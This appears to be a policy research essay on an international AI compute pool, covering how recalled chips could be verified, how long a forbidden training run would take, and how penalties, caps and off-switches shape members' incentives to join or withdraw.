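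At declared sites, inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry. They don't need to check every chip. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive and costly. They cite a 2026 American indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore read the machines' labels and also test that the machines work.

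Between visits, the other members could check where the chips are by timing their replies to a signal. A server at a known location sends the signal, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km from the server. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

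American law may soon encourage location tracking of advanced chips. In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act, which calls for such tracking, gained the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the bill. Location checks could show the other members that recalled chips were still in the country, but not what the chips were doing.

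### Are the assigned machines doing only approved work?

While chips are in the pool, the body sends them their jobs and has its own records of what they should be doing, but the members still have to check that the host isn't running anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator records what every chip did, inspectors check the records, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

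Inspectors can check a record by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to set up. Scher and Thiergart also found that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. But they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a state that lets inspectors in can be checked much sooner than one that insists on remote methods.

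The other members cannot check how compute is used from records alone. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by type of work. They conclude that their basic scheme would not withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a state with 100,000 chips, that would equal about 6,000 chips doing unknown work.

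Inspectors can compare the records with the electricity a chip uses. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (November 2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a program on the current drawn when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and the program flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

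The program required no examples of forbidden work. In two other 2026 trials that Kimpson summarises, programs learned from labelled examples of AI training. They were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but one program's detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise that was new to it.

Kimpson's method depends on a trustworthy baseline recording. When the baseline didn't include idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such an alarm would alert inspectors to the mistake, but a corrupted baseline can make the monitor miss training without warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. The trial is encouraging, but it used a single chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work on a large cluster.

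**Network measurement.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of all the data that passes through. The auditor keeps the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. The auditor can later pick a fingerprint, and the operator must then produce the matching data for inspection in a secure facility. Checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

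Nobody has built this device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the hardware for devices at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Hardware to measure the much heavier traffic between chips inside would cost about 0.2–1.5%.

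**Cryptographic proof.** Anthropic and its partners have built a prototype called FlashProve that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proof takes about 72 times as much computing as the reply. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical for a state, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the computing it uses for replies. FlashProve doesn't cover training, and a proof about one reply doesn't rule out other work on the same machines.

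A tamper-resistant meter inside a chip could count its operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and then another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips. Some chips can already attest to what software they are running, but Ansari reports that this doesn't yet work for jobs that span many chips, such as frontier training runs.

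No single method is likely to be enough. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test which combinations of power, network and chip evidence withstand attack. The table largely follows Ansari's ratings and includes what would happen to each method after a recall.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | After a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
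| Chip registry | How many chips a state should have | Near term | Still useful for counting |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are there and working | Ready | Needs the state's permission |
| Location checks | Roughly where the chips are | Near term | Work while the chips are connected |
| Power measurement | How busy a site is, and perhaps whether it is training | Ready for whole sites; small trials on single chips | Needs a baseline for the emergency jobs |
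| Network fingerprints | Whether records of traffic are genuine | Design | Allow a later audit |
| Repeating recorded jobs | Whether a job was what the operator said | Needs research and a trusted data centre | Possible afterwards, if the state releases the data |
| Proof of a model's replies | Which model produced a reply | Prototype | Affordable for a sample |
| Meters in chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs years of research | Would keep counting |

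### How long would a forbidden model take?

Checks are useful only if they reveal a problem within the breakout time, which is how long a state would need after a recall to train a model that the agreement forbids. Suppose a state recalls 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. If training uses 40% of that speed, the chips together perform

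100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's proposal, would take about 289 days, and a run of 10²⁶ would take about 29. In the four treaty proposals with training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the lowest limit, breakout would take about seven hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which these chips could perform in 35 hours.

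Newer chips would shorten all these times. With chips two and a half times as fast as the H100, such as Nvidia's GB200, 289 days would become 116. A treaty can cancel this effect by limiting recalls in H100 equivalents, since a limit of 100,000 would allow only 40,000 of the faster chips.

More efficient algorithms let a state build an equally capable model with fewer operations. They don't bring it to the limit of 10²⁷ operations any sooner, but it might never need to cross that limit. Starting from an existing model also saves operations, and a member of the pool may well have one. The next table assumes, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third and that starting from an existing model then halves what remains.

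| 100,000 recalled chips | Equivalent of today's 10²⁷ run | Equivalent of today's 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips | 289 days | 29 days |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast | 116 days | 12 days |
| Faster chips and better algorithms | 39 days | 4 days |
| Faster chips, better algorithms and an existing model | 19 days | 2 days |

In the first two rows, the state could not finish the 10²⁷ run within the specimen clause's 90-day maximum recall, but in the last two it could. Chips that the state never assigned would shorten the times further. With another 100,000 of these, it would need half as long.

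Scher and colleagues' draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. But 100,000 H100-class chips could reach that limit in 42 minutes, so inspectors would have little chance of stopping a breach in progress.

### Why is recall the hardest moment to check?

The body's own records of the machines stop once the state has changed the keys. Sensors outside the machines, such as current probes and network devices, could keep working, but somebody has to maintain and read them. If missiles are hitting data centres, inspectors may have to leave.

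The state may also have good reasons to keep them out. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains that a monitor checking a training limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. An enemy could use that information to choose targets. AI increases this risk because it can extract more from records that look harmless, including those stored years ago.

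The other members would learn very little if a state expelled inspectors. North Korea expelled inspectors and later tested a nuclear bomb, but an honest government under attack might expel them too.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using instruments alone, but inspections could also be used to spy. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests. The members of a compute pool might similarly leave military recalls unchecked and rely on other limits.

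### Four ways to check recalled machines

**Continued monitoring** gives the fastest warning. To protect the state's secrets, the equipment could report only whether the chips were doing something not on the approved list. War on the Rocks argues that the inspected state should be able to verify what a monitor collects, keeps and discloses, but says this has not been proven to work for frontier compute against a hostile government.

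The specimen clause would make this easier if states submitted their emergency programs in advance, because inspectors could record a baseline for each program in peacetime. But at the rate in Kimpson's trial, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Large training runs use many chips at once, so the monitor could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips appeared to be training together, but nobody has tested this.

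**Sealed equipment** could restrict what the chips can do, so the members could watch them less closely. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a model's text replies but not the much larger exchanges that efficient training requires. Inspectors could seal the connections and check the seals after the emergency, without seeing any of the state's data.

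Limits on communication between groups of chips suit recall unusually well, because most emergencies call for running existing models. At 16 chips per copy, a group of 128 chips could run eight copies of a large model. Scher and Thiergart think that the limits need only physical access to the machines and minor changes to existing technology. But training methods that need less communication are improving, and Ansari cites a warning that they make such limits increasingly doubtful in the long term.

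The pool couldn't seal the connections of chips while using them for a large training run. Each state could instead set aside 10,000 chips that always ran in small groups and were used to answer users' questions in ordinary times. In an emergency, the state could take these chips immediately, with the seals already in place. The pool would lose some training capacity, but the chips wouldn't be idle.

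**A later audit** lets the state keep its secrets until the emergency is over. Network fingerprints would make it harder to rewrite the records in the meantime, and auditors could interview the engineers. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. But the state would have to let a secure facility process some of its military data, and it might refuse for years.

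An audit can also come too late. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, 100,000 H100-class chips recalled for 30 days could do at most a tenth of a forbidden run before auditors arrived. Under a limit of 10²⁴, the same chips could finish a forbidden model on the first day. Small errors also matter more under the lower limit. If 6% of the chips did unexplained work for 30 days, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than 1% of the higher limit but six times the lower one.

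**A cap on the amount recalled** requires the least access, because the members only need to know how many chips the state has recalled. With 10,000 H100-class chips, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost eight years and one of 10²⁶ about 289 days, but one of 10²⁴ would take only about three days.

Some proposals already limit computing speed as well as the size of training runs. Two of those listed by Koopmanschap and Barten set absolute caps of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second. At peak speed, 10,000 H100-class chips would just reach the lower cap, and 100,000 would reach the higher one. A cap on recall works only if the remaining chips stay in the pool, but a state that hosts its own machines could take more than the cap allows. Location checks wouldn't detect this, because the chips wouldn't move. However, the body would notice at once that they had stopped running its jobs.

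With a training limit near 10²⁷, a cap and a later audit would probably be enough for most recalls, and the state could keep its military work private until the audit. With a limit near 10²⁴, the members would need seals or continued monitoring even for a recall of 10,000 chips. An armed attack is the difficult case under either limit, because the specimen clause lets the state recall all its compute when it has the strongest reasons to exclude inspectors.

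### Is compute still a good measure of capability?

All these calculations assume that a model trained with more operations is more capable. Critics argue that this connection is weakening. As algorithms improve, a training run under the limit could produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms or distributed training advanced significantly.

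Ansari lists other ways models gain abilities that a count of training operations can miss. Developers can refine an existing model, transfer abilities to it from a larger one, or give it more computing time when it answers. The last of these matters particularly for recall, because a state with 10,000 chips could run hundreds of copies of a strong model for a month without training anything, perhaps to look for weaknesses in other countries' networks.

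Price trends also support this. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the chip cost of an operation falls by 30% a year, while the price of a given amount of AI output falls by a factor of 40. These figures are rough, but cheaper chips can explain only a small part of such a fall, and more efficient models and software probably explain most of it.

If negotiators respond by lowering the limit, the agreement becomes harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, since smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They are more optimistic about known chips, because inspectors can monitor each one whatever the limit is.

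Defenders of compute limits reply that frontier AI still needs many chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. On this view, a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. The other members of a pool would also benefit from better algorithms. If one of five states recalled 100,000 chips and the other four still had 400,000 between them, it would have trouble overtaking them.

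That addresses the fear that one state will get ahead, but not the fear that a model above a certain level is dangerous whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues, who hold the second view, would let members adjust the limits and would also restrict research into more efficient training. Research restrictions would be harder to verify than chip restrictions, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a large data centre.

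The critics are right that a limit fixed for ten years would lose most of its meaning, but the problem is smaller over a single recall. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would improve by only about 30% in 90 days, so members could keep up by revising the limit annually. However, a limit that began at 10²⁷ and fell by two-thirds each year would reach 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Members would then need continuous monitoring or strong hardware limits for almost any recall. Ansari cites an estimate that meters in chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, so work on them would have to start well before the limit became that low.

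## Does a right of recall make the pool too unreliable to be worth joining?

A right of recall makes a pool less reliable, but many states would still do better with the right than without it. A state that can't get its computers back risks a very large loss in an emergency, and the pool's ordinary benefits may not make up for that risk. The case for recall is weakest when real emergencies are rare and members are strongly tempted to leave, or when a single crisis could hit every member at once.

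### Why let members out, and why lock them in?

One view is that states won't join without a way out. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. If a treaty turns out badly, the state can limit its losses, so more states are willing to sign and to promise more. Recall would also insure a state, and the state would give up less than by withdrawing, because it would keep its membership. A government could also tell its parliament that it hadn't given away computers the country might need under attack.

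By contrast, Leicht thinks a coalition trying to reach the AI frontier against American wishes would need contributions that no member could take back. Leicht thinks such a project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. In the meantime, the shock that brought the members together would fade, and AI would probably become less popular with voters. The United States could also press individual members on trade and military cooperation as well as on AI. Leicht would spend about $80 billion on cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and similar measures to maintain public support.

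Helfer's account of exit clauses supports both views. If leaving is too easy, states leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this invest less in the agreement. A member of a compute pool might build a second cluster at home instead of buying more chips for the common one. If leaving is too hard, the negotiators may never agree, or states may break the treaty once it becomes more burdensome.

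A ban on leaving doesn't always keep members in, either. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's treaty had an exit clause. Helfer notes that they all returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part. Leicht's rule would work well for money the project already holds, but less well for machines in a member's own data centre, which its government could seize.

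### How often do states use their exits?

Most treaties have some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70% of the agreements in its sample let a member withdraw. Only 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state suspend an obligation for a time while it remains a member. A right of recall is a kind of escape clause. About 6% of the agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

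Security agreements are less likely than other treaties to let members leave. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews a study of 142 treaties in which 60% had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. A compute pool that helps to defend its members would have much in common with a security agreement, so a right to leave may be less normal for the pool than the overall figure suggests.

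States seldom withdraw from treaties. Between 1945 and 2004 they ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, according to Helfer. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded in that period, only 191 had lost a member. Some lost several, which suggests that exits come in groups. But many treaties place almost no burden on their members, and recall is a smaller step than withdrawal, so states would probably recall compute more often than these figures suggest.

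Trade provides a closer comparison. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) let a country restrict imports temporarily if an unexpected surge seriously injured its producers. Members used this escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while the membership grew from about 30 countries to more than 120. That is very roughly five uses a year per hundred members. The agreement survived, but the figure understates how often members wanted relief because they also had other ways to protect their industries.

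Some human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. In a study covering 1976 to 2007, which Helfer also reviews, the countries most likely to use this power were stable democracies with strong courts. They usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Countries with weaker courts and elections often gave no details and kept suspensions in place for years. This is mildly encouraging for a pool of democracies. But voters and judges have a reason to object when their own rights are suspended, and they might welcome their government taking chips back from foreigners.

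States can also leave an organisation without destroying it. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits since 1914 and describe them as often strategic, costly and temporary. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals don't generally end organisations, although the departure of founding members can hasten their end. The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* adds that the risk of an organisation ending rises with the share of members that leave. In a pool of five founding members, each is a fifth of the membership, so one departure would matter far more than in an organisation with a hundred members.

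### A simple model with five members

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, and only illustrate how the parts fit together.

Suppose each of the five states gains 10 a year from the pool and has a 5% chance each year of an emergency. The emergency does 300 in extra harm if the state can't get its compute back, and 60 if it has a right of recall, because the chips arrive late and its staff need time to set them up. Both figures are relative to a state that kept its chips at home, so staying out of the pool counts as zero. Every other member loses 15 from the delay and disruption of each recall.

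| Average yearly result for one member | Without recall | With recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the pool | 10 | 10 |
| Its own emergencies | 5% × 300 = 15 lost | 5% × 60 = 3 lost |
| Recalls by the other four | None | 4 × 5% × 15 = 3 lost |
| Net result | −5 | 4 |

So the pool isn't worth joining without recall, but it is with recall if members use the right only in real emergencies. If each of the other members recalls at a rate *r*, the result with recall is 10 − 3 − (4 × *r* × 15), or 7 − 60*r*. This falls to zero when *r* is about 11.7%, and above that rate joining is no longer worthwhile.

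Real emergencies account for 5 of those 11.7 percentage points, so more than half of all recalls could be unfounded before a member would do better outside the pool.

The result depends heavily on how likely a real emergency is. If the yearly chance is below about 3.3%, a pool without recall is also worth joining. At a 1% chance, the result for that pool is 10 − 3 = 7. If the other members still recall at a rate of 10% because a rival keeps tempting them, the result for a pool with recall is 10 − 0.6 − 6 = 3.4, so Leicht's locked-in coalition would be the better one to join. Under the original assumptions, a pool with recall is better than one without as long as the others recall at a rate below 20%, but above 11.7% neither is worth joining.

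The gain of 10 also depends on members' trust in the pool. If they invest less because they expect recalls, and the gain falls to 6, a pool with honest recalls only breaks even.

The model is heavily simplified. In it, the five are equal, their emergencies are unrelated, and governments care only about averages. A cautious government would accept a lower average to avoid a loss of 300, which strengthens the case for recall. The weakest assumption is probably that a second recall in the same year does no more damage than the first.

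### How one recall can set off others

In a bank run, depositors take their money out because they expect others to. The bank has lent most of the money and can't repay everyone at once, so it makes sense to withdraw early. A run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

A compute pool has the same kind of queue if members hold claims to time on a shared cluster or to a common reserve. If each state's chips are in its own data centre, there is no queue, because nobody else can take them. But a run could still start, because the pool becomes less useful to the remaining members each time one leaves.

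Suppose five states have each assigned 100,000 chips to the pool, and its training run needs at least 350,000 to finish in time to be useful. One state recalls its share, leaving 400,000, so one more recall would make the run fail. Each remaining state gets a benefit of 10 if all four stay, 4 if it takes its chips home now, and nothing if it stays and another leaves. It should stay only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the other three will all stay.

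If a state is 80% sure of each of the three other members separately, the chance that it can rely on all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and it stays. If it is only 70% sure of each, the chance falls to 34% and it leaves. A small loss of confidence could empty the pool, even though only one state ever had an emergency. The danger is smaller if the run can continue more slowly on fewer chips, so members can reduce it by designing their training system to allow this.

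A crisis common to all members is more dangerous than a local one. If the five states' emergencies are unrelated, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 2.3%, or once in 44 years. If one event always hits all five, the chance of five recalls in the same year is 5%. The average result in the model is 4 in both cases. But in a year when all five states recall their compute, each member ends up with 10 − 60 − 60 = −110. With unrelated emergencies, a year that bad would occur about once in 3 million years.

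A flood, a coup or a failed power grid would usually affect one member. A war involving the members' alliance, an attack on shared software, or an American order cutting off a model they all relied on could affect every member. A pool of close allies with identical machines would be easier to run, but its members would be more likely to need their chips at the same time.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a model of two trading countries to explain why escape clauses can make cooperation last longer. They assume that political shocks hit the two countries independently, but add that linked shocks wouldn't change their central result. That claim seems reasonable for tariffs, because one country's tariff doesn't prevent another from imposing its own. But in a compute pool, linked emergencies also remove the spare machines that members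 might have lent one another.

An international pool of money already has a recall right. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, can borrow from a group of members when its own funds run short. The group has 40 participants and a total size of SDR 364.4 billion, according to the IMF, or roughly $500 billion. (The SDR is the IMF's unit of account.)

Under the IMF's *New Arrangements to Borrow*, a participant may ask for early repayment if it has a balance-of-payments need, meaning it is short of foreign currency for payments abroad. It must first consult the IMF's managing director and the other participants. The IMF then gives the participant's claim of need the "overwhelming benefit of any doubt" and repays it promptly. If the IMF doesn't have enough of the right currencies, it calls on other participants to provide them, but not on those whose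 own finances are too weak.

These terms show that states will join a large pool even when its members have a generous right of recall. But the average participant is a fortieth of the group, while each state in the example is a fifth of the pool. Central banks can also create more of their own currency in a crisis, but nobody can make chips that quickly.

A general crisis would strain the IMF's arrangement too, because fewer participants would be strong enough to cover for the rest. Some IMF directors have pointed to the effects of a country drawing on one of the Fund's credit lines and also stopping its contributions. A compute pool would have the same problem if a member recalled its chips and also asked to borrow other members' chips.

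### Can penalties stop false recalls without blocking real ones?

In the five-member model, a state in a real emergency saves 240 by recalling its chips. If a government could gain 20 by recalling them to help a national company, any penalty between 20 and 240 would deter that recall but still allow the emergency one. Rosendorff and Milner reach a similar conclusion about trade agreements. If the penalty for using an escape clause is too small, states use it constantly, and if it is too large, they abandon the whole agreement under pressure. A state that accepts the penalty also signals that it intends to return to the rules.

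Compensation works well in this range. Under full compensation, a state that recalled its compute would owe the other four members 60. These payments would offset a state's losses from other members' recalls, so the 11.7% threshold would disappear. An honest member would pay an average of 3 a year for its own recalls, and its net result would still be 4. A state at war may be unable to pay for years, though it could repay in computing time instead. A fixed number of hours would be worth less each year as the pool grew, so the treaty should count the debt as a share of the pool's capacity.

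GATT's history is a reason not to rely on compensation alone. A country that used the escape clause to restrict imports was supposed to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. Helfer cites research showing that compensation and retaliation both became rare, even as countries used the clause more. Members came to rely instead on conditions that a country had to meet before it could restrict imports, and other members could challenge its claim to have met them.

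A compute pool would need such conditions too, because a fixed penalty fails when the temptation to withdraw is very large. If the United States offered a member benefits worth 300 to pull out its chips, a penalty high enough to deter that member would also deter a state under attack from recalling its own. The treaty would have to require evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

**Forfeited equity** could then provide the larger penalty, if it applied only after a panel had rejected the state's reasons. Suppose the state would lose a stake worth 350, and the panel was right nine times out of ten. An honest state would expect to lose 35, much less than the 240 it would save. A state that had accepted the American offer would expect to lose 315, slightly more than the offer was worth. The body would need to hold the equity itself, so that it didn't depend on the losing state to pay. This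 would keep much of Leicht's commitment device, because members' money would stay locked in even if they recalled their machines for a time.

**Losing access to shared models** is easy to enforce while the body runs the models on its own machines, but it is a poor automatic penalty because a state under cyberattack may need those models more than ever. The body could instead withhold new frontier models from a state that the panel had ruled against, leaving it the models it uses for defence. Even this does little to a state that already has a copy of the weights.

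Requiring notice does little to stop false recalls. A government that has long planned one can easily wait three days, unlike a government under attack. Notice is more useful against runs because it gives members time to reassure each other, but it also warns everyone that a state is leaving. It therefore makes sense only for large recalls.

A cap on immediate recalls may be the best single remedy. Suppose each state can immediately recall only 10% of its chips, and each such recall lowers the others' results by 1.5 instead of 15. If those chips are enough for the emergency, a member's average result rises to 10 − 3 − 0.3 = 6.7. Joining would still be worthwhile if every other member made such a recall once a year. If all five recalled at once, the pool would still have 450,000 of its 500,000 chips, so members would have little reason to rush to recall their chips before others did. The cap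 fails when a state needs far more than 10% of its chips, as it might in a war.

Reserve capacity lets the pool meet a recall without interrupting its main work. But if a crisis hit all five members, a reserve of 100,000 chips, enough to cover one member's whole share, would give each state only 20,000. A shared reserve would also give states a reason to claim chips early, while a fixed reserve for each state would not.

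Members might also find ways around the penalties. Rosendorff and Milner note that countries often used anti-dumping rules as a cheaper substitute for the trade escape clause. A pool member that wanted to avoid the penalty for a recall could report a cooling fault and quietly use its chips for something else. The pool would need rules for long outages similar to those for recalls, or only honest members would be penalized.

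Reputation may deter false recalls even without a formal penalty. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that states and financial markets trust a country less after it withdraws from an international organisation. A recall within agreed rules should do less damage to a state's reputation, since the state stays a member and promises to return the chips. This helps honest states, but it would also make reputation a weaker check on recall than on withdrawal.

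### Recall and off-switches against a dominant member

Recall restores a state's own capacity, whereas an off-switch denies capacity to others. The difference matters most when one member is much stronger than the rest.

Suppose one state has assigned 600,000 chips and four others have assigned 100,000 each. If the strong state starts using the pool for its own purposes, the other four can recall their chips. They can then defend their networks and run the models they have. But their 400,000 chips are split among four countries, and the strong state still has 600,000. Recall makes the four less dependent on the strong state but does little to stop it.

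An off-switch could stop the 600,000 chips if it still worked after the strong state had taken control of the buildings, which is why Forethought would give one to every founding member. But the smaller states might hesitate to use it, because they would lose the pool's benefits too. And unless the weights were split, shutting down the chips would be too late if the strong state had already copied the model to machines elsewhere.

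The right of recall can conflict with the off-switch. If the off-switch covers recalled chips, other members can cancel a recall during an emergency. If it doesn't, the strong state can escape the off-switch by declaring an emergency. The treaty could exempt a small recall from the off-switch and leave every other chip subject to it. The exemption should be a fixed number of chips rather than a percentage, because a 10% exemption would cover 60,000 of the strong state's chips but only 10,000 of each other member's.

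A strong member could also use recall as a threat. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Helfer describes how it used its departure and the loss of its funding to press both organisations to change before it rejoined. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals by economically powerful states seemed to help organisations survive, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. A compute pool might survive in the same way, but the smaller members would probably have to accept the strong state's terms. A fixed limit on recall would weaken the threat, unless the strong state had custody of most of the machines.
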